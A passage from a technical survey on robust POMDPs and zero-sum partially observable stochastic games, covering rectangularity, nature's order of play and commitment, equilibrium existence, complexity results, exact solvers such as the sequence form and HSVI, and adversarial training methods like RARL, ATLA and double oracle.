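Much depends on which probabilities nature can choose independently. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose independently for each state, though its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. It is a-rectangular if nature can choose independently for each action. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two states whose exit probabilities are p and q. If p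 and q can each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and q must equal 2p, it is not, because choosing p also determines q.

Rectangularity lets a planner compute nature's worst choice one state at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this allows planners to adapt the standard algorithms for ordinary MDPs. It also relates (s, a)-rectangular problems to stochastic games in which the players move in turn, and s-rectangular problems to games in which they move simultaneously. If nature has a separate choice for every action, it can respond to each one as if it had seen the agent's move. If one choice has to cover several actions, the agent may gain by being unpredictable.

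Bovy and colleagues prove that a robust POMDP can be translated into a POSG between the agent and nature. Nature's actions are the probabilities it may choose, and the POSG's state records which of them are already fixed. Every policy in one model has a counterpart in the other, and corresponding pairs of policies give the agent the same expected return. The translation does not require rectangularity, unlike the equivalence that Latha and colleagues later proved, but it goes only from robust POMDPs to POSGs.

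The designer also has to choose the order of play, which determines whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing, and the stickiness, which determines when nature's choices become permanent.

### When nature sees the agent's action first

Their example for the order of play has a single decision. Action a wins 300 with probability p, and action b wins 300 with probability 1 − p. Nature chooses one value of p, between 0.1 and 0.9, for both actions.

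Suppose nature sees the agent's action before choosing p. It chooses p = 0.1 if the agent chose a, and p = 0.9 if the agent chose b. Either way, the agent wins with probability 0.1, so the value is 30 and all policies are equally good.

Suppose instead that nature has to choose p first and the agent does not see the choice. An agent that tosses a fair coin between a and b now wins half the time, whatever p is, and earns 150. If nature chooses p = 0.5, the agent cannot do better, so the value is 150. Bovy and colleagues point out that simultaneous moves give the same result, because in both cases neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

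This is consistent with the earlier point that the agent loses nothing by announcing its policy. The value is still 150 if nature knows that the agent will toss a fair coin. The agent loses its protection only if nature sees how the coin landed. The same is true of the sensor game in which the detour yields 4. The coin toss guarantees 5 there, but if the adversary could see how the agent had decided to treat the report, the best guarantee would be the detour's 4.

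The right order of moves depends on the threat. An attacker who intercepts the agent's commands sees each action before interfering with it. A motor's wear is not chosen to counter each command, so modeling it as an adversary that sees the action first exaggerates the danger.

Overestimating nature in this way leaves the guarantee valid but can lead to a poor policy. In the version with value 30, always choosing a is as good as any other policy, so a solver might return it. If nature actually moves first, that policy still guarantees only 30, and its exploitability is 120. The coin toss would then guarantee five times as much, but it is no better than always choosing a in the version the solver was given.

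Grand-Clément notes that randomising may also be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments, because it delegates part of the decision to a random number generator.

The order of moves can still matter when nature's choices are partly separate. Bovy and colleagues give an a-rectangular example in which nature keeps its chosen probabilities for the whole game. The value is 51 3/7 if nature does not see the agent's first action, but 40 if it does, because nature can then choose the probabilities that are worst for that action.

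### When nature has to commit

Bovy and colleagues illustrate the range of stickiness with a delivery drone whose chance of drifting off course is uncertain. A dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so nature should choose once and keep to its choice. They call this full stickiness, which corresponds to static uncertainty in the robust MDP literature. Wind changes from moment to moment, so nature should be able to choose again at every step, which they call zero stickiness or dynamic uncertainty. In an intermediate case, a town might try out different positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, so the probability of detection is fixed only from then on.

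In an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP, the value is the same whether or not nature has to commit, at least for a fixed number of steps or for discounted rewards. Bovy and colleagues credit this result to a 2005 paper by Garud Iyengar. The agent sees the state, so it has an optimal policy that needs no memory. Against this policy, nature faces the same situation each time a state and action recur, so it has no reason to change its choice. Rectangularity lets nature combine its worst choices for all state-action pairs into one permanent choice.

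This argument fails when the state is hidden, because the agent then needs memory. The agent may remember different things on two visits to the same state and so act differently, which means nature may do better by choosing different probabilities on each visit.

Bovy and colleagues prove this with an example that is still (s, a)-rectangular. In simplified terms, the agent takes a north road or a south road, with equal chance, and ends up at place P or place Q. The north road leads to P nine times out of ten and otherwise to Q. The south road always leads to Q. The agent remembers the road but cannot see which place it has reached, and must then choose action a or b. Nature chooses p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.9.

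| Place | Average reward for a | Average reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| P | 200p | 100(1 − p) |
| Q | 100(1 − q) | 200q |

On the south road, the agent is certainly at Q. Nature does best with q = 1/3, which makes both actions worth 66 2/3. On the north road, the agent is probably at P and chooses b two-thirds of the time. If it is at Q instead, nature does best with q = 0.1, which minimizes the value of b.

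If nature can choose q separately for each road, it chooses q = 0.1 on the north road and q = 1/3 on the south road. The north road is then worth about 64.3 to the agent and the south road 66 2/3, for an average of 65.5. If nature has to commit to one q before the road is known, its best choice is q = 1/3, and both roads are worth 66 2/3.

Commitment by nature also changes the agent's best policy. On the north road, the agent chooses a with probability 1/3 in both versions. On the south road, it should choose a with probability 2/3 if nature can change q and 7/10 if nature has to commit. Using the wrong policy has a price:

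| The agent's probability of a on the south road | Guarantee if nature has to commit | Guarantee if nature can change q |
|---|---|---|
| 7/10 | 66 2/3 | 62 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

If a designer wrongly assumes that nature cannot commit, the policy's guarantee is at most 1 1/6 below the best available. If the designer wrongly assumes that nature must commit, the guarantee is 2 5/6 below the best available and 4 below the return guaranteed under that assumption.

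An agent that forgot which road it had taken would behave the same way on both, so nature would have no reason to use two values of q. The agent's best guarantee would then be about 56.2, whether or not nature had to commit. Remembering the road raises that guarantee by roughly 10, even though it gives nature a reason to vary q.

Forcing nature to commit cannot lower the agent's value, because it only removes options from nature. Bovy and colleagues add further uncertain steps to their example to show the effect of partial commitment. The value is about 74.0 if nature commits at the start, 71.9 if a probability becomes fixed only once it might have influenced what happened, and about 70.8 if nature never has to commit.

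These differences are small, but so are the examples, and published methods do not all solve the same game. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods for robust POMDPs. Four let nature choose again at every step after seeing the agent's action, and two make it commit before the agent moves. One of the four, from a 2018 paper by Soroush Saghafian, assumes a single unknown model fixed from the start, but its algorithm lets nature keep changing the model. If nature is hostile, this mismatch is safe, but it may make the policy more cautious than the stated problem requires.

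### Whether an equilibrium exists

Each example so far has had a value that the players could reach. Bovy and colleagues prove that every robust POMDP with a fixed number of steps has such a value. The standard theorem for finite games does not apply here, because nature has infinitely many probabilities to choose from.

The proof replaces the POSG with an equivalent game in which neither player observes anything during play. The state of this new game summarises the possible histories and nature's policy so far. A player can do as well by randomly selecting a complete plan at the start as by randomising at each step. The agent has only finitely many such plans, although nature has infinitely many. By a 1986 theorem of López and Vercher on convex games of this kind, the lower and upper values are therefore equal.

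The result also covers fully observable robust MDPs without rectangularity, a case that Bovy and colleagues say nobody had shown in general. Equal lower and upper values mean that neither player loses by announcing a policy first. The order of play still matters, because whether nature sees the agent's actions is part of the rules, and each set of rules has its own value.

For discounted rewards with no fixed end, Bovy and colleagues left the existence of an equilibrium as an open problem in 2024. Their own theorem goes a long way towards answering it. If no reward exceeds R in size, all the rewards from step K onwards are worth at most γᴷR/(1 − γ). Stopping the game at step K therefore changes the lower and upper values by at most that amount each. The shortened game has a value by the finite-horizon theorem, because a state that includes the step number can have the discount built into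 its rewards. The lower and upper values of the endless game therefore differ by at most

2γᴷR/(1 − γ),

which shrinks to zero as K grows. Since this holds for every K, they must be equal.

The game therefore has a value, and each player has policies that guarantee a result arbitrarily close to it. An exact equilibrium also requires policies that reach the value. This argument does not show that such policies exist, and there appears to be no published proof that they do for discounted robust POMDPs in general. Latha and colleagues, whose 2026 equivalence includes discounted rewards, define the value as the best result the agent can guarantee, which does not depend on an equilibrium. The missing proof matters little to a designer, because a policy that guarantees a result within 0.001 of the value is as useful as one that reaches it.

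### An adversary that chooses only the starting conditions

Many hidden faults do not change during an episode. In these cases, the adversary makes one choice before play begins, and the rest of the game is an ordinary POMDP for the agent. The sensor game is a very small example, since its adversary acts only once.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which several experts disagree about how to model a problem, such as the conservation of an endangered bird. Nature selects one expert's model and must keep it. The uncertainty is not rectangular, because selecting an expert fixes all the probabilities together. An algorithm that assumed rectangularity and let nature choose again at each step would prepare the agent for combinations of probabilities that no expert proposed. Bovy and colleagues call this approach overly conservative for such problems.

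Adding an opening step, in which nature selects the model and the agent has only a dummy action, turns robust reinforcement learning into a partially observable stochastic game. Once all the agent's plans are listed, finding the equilibrium means solving a single table of plans against models. The agent mixes plans so that its average reward is acceptable under every model.

In tests on small versions of RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks on a grid, the guaranteed reward was close to what the agent could have earned if it had known the correct model, and far above the worst result of optimising for the wrong one. In these problems, the agent could gather information and adapt, and nature could not respond by changing the model.

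Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, applies the same idea to the board game Battleship. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over ship layouts before the game starts. The agent fires at one cell at a time and learns whether the shot missed, hit or sank a ship. Once the layout is fixed, nothing else in the environment is random. The agent wants to sink every ship in as few shots as possible. (Ahuja's own terms run the other way: the player who hunts the ships is the attacker, and the one who places them is the defender.)

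Existence is easier to prove here than for robust POMDPs in general. With a finite number of steps, the agent has finitely many complete plans. Ahuja assumes that the adversary can choose any mixture of a finite list of distributions. The expected number of shots is linear in the agent's mixture of plans and in the adversary's distribution, so the game has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games.

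Linearity also makes a fixed agent easier to test. At least one distribution on the finite list does as much damage as any mixture of them, so the tester only has to check the list. The adversary may still need a mixture at equilibrium, because an agent that knew which distribution was coming could prepare for it.

A tester also has to look at whole layouts. Ahuja proves that two distributions can match on each hidden feature taken separately and still differ in difficulty for the same agent. In Battleship, matching how often ships occupy each cell does not guarantee equal difficulty, because difficulty also depends on which cells are occupied together.

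Ahuja trained agents in three ways and tested them on uniformly random layouts and on layouts that spread the ships out. The table shows the average number of shots for each method over three training runs, where fewer is better.

| Training layouts | Uniform test | Spread-out test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 90.00 | 100.33 | 10.33 |
| Fixed mixture of uniform and shifted | 91.33 | 94.47 | 3.13 |
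| Alternating uniform and stress layouts | 93.33 | 84.44 | −8.89 |

After training on the fixed mixture, the agent needed about 1.3 more shots on uniform layouts and nearly 6 fewer on spread-out ones. After alternating training, it needed about 3.3 more on uniform layouts and about 16 fewer on spread-out ones. But the agent in alternating training had practised on the stress layouts, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on layouts it had never seen.

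The 10.33 figure also needs caution. The agent trained only on uniform layouts reportedly averaged 100.33 shots on the spread-out test, but 100.00 in its worst tenth of games. The worst games are those that take the most shots, so their average cannot be lower than the overall average, and at least one of the figures must be wrong. All the trained agents were weaker than the best hand-written strategies, and the results come from one game.

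None of these three methods solves for an equilibrium, because the training layouts were chosen in advance. In a second experiment, Ahuja alternated between training an adversary against the current agent and training the agent on an equal mix of that adversary's layouts and uniform layouts. A best-responding adversary would make the game at least as hard as uniform layouts do, because it could choose uniform layouts itself. In four of the nine rounds, the agent needed fewer shots against the trained adversary than against uniform layouts.

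Ahuja attributes this to too little training for the adversary. With four times as many training steps, the adversary in one run went from making the game 1.42 shots easier than uniform layouts to making it 0.10 shots harder. That comparison covers a single round, and both differences are far smaller than the paper's conservative allowance for sampling error. A trained adversary that does less damage than a random one has not found the agent's worst case, so using it to measure exploitability will make the agent look safer than it is.

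## The cost of solving the game exactly

A trained adversary such as Ahuja's can fail to find the agent's worst case. An exact solver avoids this because it accounts for every policy the adversary could use. Exact solving is difficult because the number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the length of the game.

### Counting policies

A deterministic policy assigns an action to every history after which the player has to act. If each observation has two possible values, a player has one history before its first move, two before its second, four before its third, and so on. The player's own past actions don't increase this count, because a deterministic policy already fixes them. Over five stages, that makes 31 histories. With two actions available at each, the player has 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. Over ten stages, it has 1,023 histories and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with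 308 digits.

With |A| actions, |O| observations and H stages, the number of deterministic policies is

|A| to the power (|O|ᴴ − 1)/(|O| − 1).

The number of hidden states does not appear in this formula, so even a game with two states can be very hard to solve.

The most direct way to solve a zero-sum game is to build a table with a row for each of the agent's policies and a column for each of the adversary's, then search for the best mixture of rows. If each player has two actions and two observations, the table for a five-stage game would have 2⁶² entries, or about 4.6 billion billion.

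### The sequence form

Most of that table is repetition, because two policies that differ only in their response to one late observation take up separate rows. The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s, avoids this by giving each sequence of a player's own observations and actions a single weight. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) compare their own method with this exact one in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

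The weight x of a sequence is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses its own actions along it. In the sensor game, the agent has nine deterministic policies, because it can make any of three choices after each of two reports. The sequence form needs only six weights, three for each report, and each set of three must add up to 1. In general, the weights satisfy

Σₐ x(h, a) = x(h⁻) for every history h,

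where h⁻ is the part of h that ends with the player's latest action. The empty sequence has weight 1.

Let y be the adversary's weights. For a pair of sequences σ₁ and σ₂, let g(σ₁, σ₂) be the reward at the end of the pair, multiplied by the probability that the environment produces the observations in it. The agent's expected total reward is

Σ x(σ₁) y(σ₂) g(σ₁, σ₂), summed over all pairs.

This is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed. Linear programming can therefore find a maximin policy in time polynomial in the size of the linear program.

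With two actions and two observations, a player has about 1.4 million action-observation sequences of up to ten steps. The last observation comes too late to affect any action, so the program needs only about half as many weights, 699,051. This is far fewer than the 2¹⁰²³ policies, but each further stage multiplies the number of weights by about four. The rewards are a bigger burden because they depend on pairs of sequences, and two such players can have about 293 billion pairs over ten stages.

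### What the hardness results cover

Readers can easily mistake a hardness result about teams for one about an agent and its adversary. The results below all concern whether some policy achieves a given level of reward when the horizon is at most the number of states.

| Problem | Players | Policies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | One | Deterministic or randomised | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | A team of two or more with a shared reward | Deterministic or randomised | NEXP-complete |
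| Competitive POSG | Two opposing teams | Deterministic | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |
| Zero-sum POSG | One agent and one adversary | Randomised | PSPACE-hard, and solvable in exponential time |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of them. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the POMDP result in 1987. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that Dec-POMDPs are among the hardest problems in this class, even with two team members.

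In 2007, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk published a result on the complexity of competitive POSGs. They studied the problem of deciding whether one team has a policy with positive expected reward whatever the other team does. Its complexity class is NEXP with the added ability to solve any problem in NP in a single step. The problem concerns deterministic policies, unlike the search for an equilibrium, in which players may randomise.

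The last row of the table follows from earlier results. A POMDP is a zero-sum POSG whose adversary can do nothing, so the POSG is at least as hard. The sequence form gives the upper bound, because its linear program is exponentially large but can be solved in time polynomial in that size. Every problem solvable in exponential time is also in NEXP, so in this classification an agent facing one adversary has a problem no harder than a cooperating team's, and probably easier. The sequence form works because a single player remembers everything it has seen and done, whereas each member of a team remembers only its own part.

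Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy earns more than a given total reward. The result holds with or without discounting, and it extends to zero-sum POSGs because they include POMDPs.

With discounting, a solver can approximate the game's value by cutting the game off after a fixed number of stages, but that number may be large. If γ is 0.95 and no reward exceeds 1 in magnitude, stopping after 149 stages guarantees a value within 0.01 of the true one. Without discounting, even approximating the value is undecidable.

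### From beliefs to occupancy states

POMDP solvers save computation by treating histories that lead to the same belief as equivalent. This shortcut does not work in a POSG if both players have private information.

Delage and colleagues show the difficulty with a two-stage version of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, then player 2 chooses without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 chooses heads with probability p, player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff to −|2p − 1|. Player 1's best choice is therefore p = ½, which makes the value of the game 0.

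But at p = ½, every strategy for player 2 is equally good. A solver that considered only the second stage might therefore return a policy in which player 2 always plays heads. In the full game, player 1 could then switch to heads and win every time. Solving each stage separately and combining the answers can produce a policy that is easy to exploit.

To plan one stage at a time, a solver needs a summary of everything both players might have seen and done. The occupancy state provides this. It gives the probability of every combination of the two players' private histories, once the rules they have followed so far are fixed:

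σ(h₁, h₂) = the probability that player 1 has history h₁ and player 2 has history h₂.

Some papers include the hidden state in the same distribution. Delage and colleagues instead calculate the state's probability from each pair of histories.

A decision rule, written β, gives a player's action probabilities for each of its histories at one stage. If both players' rules for the current stage are known, the next occupancy state follows with certainty, because it already covers every random outcome. Delage and colleagues prove that its value V satisfies

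V(σ) = max over β₁ of min over β₂ of [r(σ, β₁, β₂) + γ V(σ′)],

where r is the agent's expected reward at this stage and σ′ is the next occupancy state. In the pennies game, the occupancy state after the first stage is just p, and V is −|2p − 1|.

Neither player observes the occupancy state, which exists only in the solver's calculations. If each player has two actions and two observations, this distribution can cover 4⁹ × 4⁹ pairs of histories, or about 69 billion, before the tenth move. Occupancy states let the solver plan stage by stage, but the number of history pairs still grows exponentially.

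### Heuristic search value iteration

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) is a method for POMDPs that concentrates on the beliefs that matter most to the solution. Delage and colleagues extend it to zero-sum POSGs by replacing beliefs with occupancy states. The solver maintains an upper and a lower bound on V and repeats these steps:

1. Start from the initial occupancy state. Use linear programs to choose an optimistic decision rule for each player, based on the upper bound for the agent and the lower bound for the adversary.
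2. Calculate the next occupancy state and continue until the bounds are close enough or the game ends.
3. Work back to the start. At each stage, store new strategies for the rest of the game with limits on what they can achieve, which tightens the bounds.
4. Stop when the bounds at the initial occupancy state differ by no more than the chosen error.

The bounds also apply to occupancy states the solver has not visited, because V's rate of change is limited. Without discounting, if the probabilities in two occupancy states differ by a total of d, the states' values differ by at most ½ × d × (the number of stages left) × (the range of possible rewards).

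The stored strategies also deal with the problem in the pennies game. For player 2, the solver can store "always heads", which gives player 1 an average of 2p − 1, and "always tails", which gives 1 − 2p. The linear program that finds player 1's best p also finds the best mixture of these two strategies, which plays each with probability 1/2. Player 2 therefore gets a safe policy for the full game.

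Delage and colleagues prove that the method reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time. They tested it on five very small games, with two to four states, two to four actions and one to three observations per player. The table shows how long each method took to bring the error below 1% of the largest possible gap, or the gap left after an hour if it did not get there. CFR+, a method from computer poker, repeatedly goes through the whole game tree and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

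| Game and horizon | HSVI | Sequence form | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger, 3 | 2 min | 1 s | 8 s |
| Adversarial Tiger, 4 | 2.6% gap | 8 s | 13 min |
| Recycling Robot, 4 | 4.9% gap | 13 s | 1.5% gap |
| Recycling Robot, 5 | 10.7% gap | No result | No result |
| Competitive Tiger, 4 | 4.8% gap | 14 min | No result |
| Competitive Tiger, 5 | 53.3% gap | No result | No result |

The sequence form gives exact answers and was the fastest of the three methods in almost every case it could finish, but it failed abruptly as the number of stages grew. In Competitive Tiger, each player has four actions and three observations, so going from four stages to five can increase the number of reward pairs from about 48 million to 6.9 billion.

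HSVI still returned a policy at that point, but a gap of 53.3% is too wide to be much of a guarantee. This is the gap between the solver's own bounds, because calculating best responses to the policies also ran out of time, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods plan as if someone could see the occupancy state. They instead give each player an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own decision rules. The only occupancy state in both players' sets is the true one.

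In the pennies game, player 2 does not know how player 1 chose, so player 2's set contains every p from 0 to 1. Player 2 has to prepare for all of them, and tossing a coin is the only rule that player 1 cannot exploit. The reformulation provably preserves the game's values, its equilibria and what each player knows. This makes it possible to apply point-based value iteration, which improves the solution at a growing sample of occupancy states.

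Each improvement still takes a lot of computation, because it optimises both players' decision rules together. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits each improvement into two steps, in which the solver chooses player 1's rule and then player 2's reply to it. The players in the game still move simultaneously, and player 1 loses nothing because the reply depends only on the probabilities in player 1's rule. Once that rule is fixed, the solver can work out player 2's best reply separately for each of player 2's histories.

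The table compares the two versions. Each entry gives the running time and the exploitability of the resulting policy.

| Game and horizon | Both rules together | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Mabc, 7 | 3,298 s; 0.04 | 178 s; 0.00 |
| Recycling Robot, 10 | 23,798 s; 0.05 | 1,616 s; 0.00 |
| Adversarial Tiger, 10 | 7,648 s; 0.05 | 287 s; 0.02 |
| Competitive Tiger, 7 | 1,685 s; 0.06 | 450 s; 0.08 |
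| Adversarial Tiger, 14 | Timed out | 1,840 s; 0.18 |

In the same tests, HSVI timed out on all four games from horizon 4 onwards. The new method did worse in some cases, running slower on Recycling Robot at horizons 3 and 4 and producing slightly more exploitable policies for Competitive Tiger at horizons 4, 5 and 7.

Escudie and colleagues describe the computation needed for each improvement as polynomial, meaning polynomial in the size of the data the solver stores. That data includes the players' histories, whose number can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

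*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* reaches longer horizons by working only on the occupancy states that arise when the two players' current policies play each other, instead of covering the whole space. The solver keeps one policy for each player and calculates what each guarantees against a best response. A linear program then finds a better decision rule for each stage, which the solver averages into the current policy instead of replacing it. A little random exploration keeps the solver from ignoring histories that the current policies never reach.

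On Mabc with 100 stages, this took 1,920 seconds and gave an exploitability of 0.03, where the game value was about 1.06. Recycling Robot with 100 stages took 4,180 seconds, but the exploitability was 0.68, or about 14% of the value. All these exploitability figures are approximate, so they are weaker evidence than a proven bound.

A solver could not reach horizons of 100 if it had to treat every history separately. Many histories in these games are equivalent for future play, and a solver can merge them without losing anything. Delage and colleagues say this merging is why HSVI can keep improving on longer versions of Recycling Robot. A game with fewer equivalent histories could be much harder at the same horizon.

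The newest method is also not clearly the best. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, it reached an exploitability of 0.24 in 824 seconds, while the method that chooses one rule at a time reportedly reached 0.02 in 287 seconds. But the two papers' results are not directly comparable. For example, they used different versions of CFR+. One ran out of memory at horizon 7, while the other finished at horizon 10.

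### When the opponent sees everything

The problem becomes much smaller if only one player lacks information. In a one-sided POSG, the adversary sees the state and everything the agent has seen and done. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the adversary as uncertain only about the action the agent is about to take.

As in Hammar and Stadler's intrusion game, a belief over states is then enough for planning. If the adversary chooses action a₂ in state s with probability π₂(a₂ | s), the agent's belief after its own action a₁ and observation o becomes

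b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′, o | s, a₁, a₂), summed over s and a₂.

This is the POMDP update with the adversary's behaviour included. The belief has one probability per state, however long the game has lasted. With two states, a single number replaces the 69 billion pairs of histories in the earlier example.

The value of the game is also convex in the agent's belief b. The adversary knows the state, so for any fixed agent policy it can choose the most damaging reply for each starting state separately. The policy's worst-case return is therefore the average of its worst-case returns from each state, weighted by b, which makes it linear in b. The value at b is the highest of these linear functions across all the agent's policies, and the maximum of linear functions is convex.

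In the sensor game, let b be the probability that the left side is safe, which so far has always been ½. The adversary can make the report worthless by falsifying it half the time, and the agent can always ignore it. The value is therefore

V(b) = max(10b, 6, 10(1 − b)).

The three parts correspond to going left, taking the detour and going right. The detour is best when b is between 0.4 and 0.6.

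*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) uses this structure for games in which one player controls a team of units hunting an evader who can see them. The solver needs only the units' positions and a belief about where the evader is. In 2017, Karel Horák and colleagues combined the same idea with HSVI to solve one-sided POSGs in general. Their algorithm tightens an upper and a lower bound on V by solving a series of one-stage games, each at one belief. It can handle games with no fixed end, which a solver that tracked complete histories would have to cut short.

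### Which threat models are one-sided

Many of the threat models in robust reinforcement learning already give the adversary full information, or could do so without changing the game.

| Threat model | What the adversary knows | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues' attacks on observations | The state, the agent's observations and its past actions | One-sided |
| Zhang and colleagues' false states | The true state and the false one it showed | One-sided if it also sees the agent's past actions |
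| Hammar and Stadler's network intrusion | Everything, including alerts and past defensive measures | One-sided |
| Ahuja's ship layouts | The layout it chose; it never acts again | One-sided |
| Bovy and colleagues' robust POMDPs | The agent's past actions, but not necessarily its observations | Two-sided in general |

For the ship layouts, the adversary has no more choices to make, so letting it watch the rest of the game would change nothing. A robust POMDP also becomes one-sided if nature sees the state and all the agent's observations. But if nature has to commit to its probabilities, they become part of the hidden state, and the agent needs a belief over all their possible values, which may form a continuous range.

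One-sided games are easier only by comparison. The hardness result of McMahan and colleagues for defence against false observations already applies to them.

A designer can also make a two-sided threat easier to solve by treating it as one-sided. The guarantee is still valid but may be lower than necessary. The agent can still randomise its next action, which the adversary cannot see in advance, but it can no longer keep an earlier choice secret. For example, if the agent is player 1 in the two-stage pennies game, an adversary that sees past actions knows which side the agent chose, and the value falls from 0 to −1.

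The number of states also limits which games can be solved exactly. Intrusion response needs only three states, but Battleship has a separate hidden state for every possible ship layout. The simulated robots have continuous positions and speeds, so no solver can list their states. For problems of that kind, researchers usually train neural networks for both players and accept an approximate answer.

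## Training an agent and an adversary against each other

Deep reinforcement learning represents each player's policy as a neural network and improves it through experience, so nobody has to list the policies. In the simplest two-player approach, the agent trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the new agent, and the two keep alternating. Each turn is a single-player learning problem, for which good algorithms already exist. But training each player to respond well to the other's current policy does not always lead to an equilibrium.

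### Two methods that take turns

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary. They wanted policies that would still work if the robot's mass or the floor's friction differed from the simulator's, and they argued that such differences act on the robot like extra forces. The adversary in their method, RARL, therefore pushes on chosen points of the robot's body, such as a walker's feet. This is a zero-sum stochastic game in which both players see the full state.

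The adversary can learn subtle attacks. In one task, a cart has to balance an upright pole. When the cart is moving quickly, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to keep it up. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down. The designer has to limit the adversary's force, since a strong enough adversary can always make the agent fail, and the agent then learns nothing.

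Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task and compared them with policies from the same learning algorithm without an adversary. RARL's policies coped better with changes in mass and friction. They also earned more on average on the four harder tasks when no adversary was present. The rewards of the best single policies, again with no adversary, were closer:

| Task | Best policy without an adversary in training | Best RARL policy |
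|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

By definition, no policy can have a higher natural return than the best policy for the case without an adversary. If RARL did better on that measure, ordinary training must not have found that policy. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk, and their adversary gives the agent difficult situations to practise on. The comparison also slightly favours RARL, because both methods ran for the same number of iterations but each RARL iteration collects additional experience to train the adversary.

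In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent and adversary in turns, but let the adversary falsify the agent's observations. They called this alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent's turn is harder than in RARL because, with the adversary fixed, the agent faces a POMDP rather than an MDP. POMDP solvers cannot handle robot control problems this large, so Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent neural network to give the agent memory.

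The table shows the lowest average reward each agent earned under six types of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries. The agents in the last column were also trained with a smoothness penalty, which discourages an agent from acting differently in a state than in nearby false states.

| Simulated body | Memory, no ATLA | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty |
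|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 784 | 976 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker2d | 1259 | 2213 | 3219 | 3239 |
| Ant | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | −886 | 2170 | 2485 | 4806 |

Memory helped on all four bodies once the agent had an adversary to practise against. The smoothness penalty mattered most on Ant, which has 111 readings, while the others have 17 or fewer. On Ant, an agent with only the penalty scored 2511, compared with 716 for ATLA with memory. An attacker can exploit either a weak plan or erratic responses in the network itself. Practising against an adversary improves the plan, and the penalty reduces the erratic responses.

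### Why taking turns can fail

If both players in the sensor game find a perfect reply at every turn, their strategies cycle. The agent starts by following the report, so the adversary falsifies every report. The agent switches to acting against the report, so the adversary stops falsifying. The agent then goes back to following the report, and the adversary starts falsifying again.

The agent never tries the detour, its only maximin policy, because another choice always earns more against the latest adversary. If training stops after one of the agent's turns, the agent will have just earned 10, the highest reward in the game, with a policy whose worst-case return is 0.

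Neural networks change gradually, which can dampen these swings but does not always remove them. In matching pennies, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of choosing heads. For a stake of 1, the average payoff to the first player, who wants the coins to match, is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The first player gains by raising p when q is above ½, and the second gains by lowering q when p is above ½. If each player follows the slope of its own payoff in very small steps, p changes in proportion to q − ½ and q in proportion to ½ − p. The point (p, q) then circles the equilibrium at (½, ½) without getting closer to it.

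Training the agent and adversary in turns has also caused problems in practice. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) cite later studies in which RARL sometimes converged to poor policies. They suggest that alternating methods struggle because the two players' learning has to stay in balance.

In both small games, the average over a full cycle is more useful than the latest policy. In matching pennies, p and q both average ½ over a cycle. In the sensor game, the adversary falsifies half of all reports over a cycle, and the agent's best reply to that average is the detour. This suggests keeping the old policies and training against a mixture of them.

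### Double oracle and policy space response oracles

The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, builds up a population of policies for each player:

1. Start each population with one or a few policies.
2. Fill in a payoff matrix with the agent's average return for every pairing of an agent policy with an adversary policy.
3. Find an equilibrium of this small game, which gives each player a mixture of the policies in its population.
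4. For each player, find the best response to the other's mixture, searching all possible policies.
5. Stop if neither player can improve. Otherwise, add the new best responses to the populations and return to step 2.

In the sensor game, this takes four rounds. The adversary's two basic policies are to pass on every report or to falsify every report.

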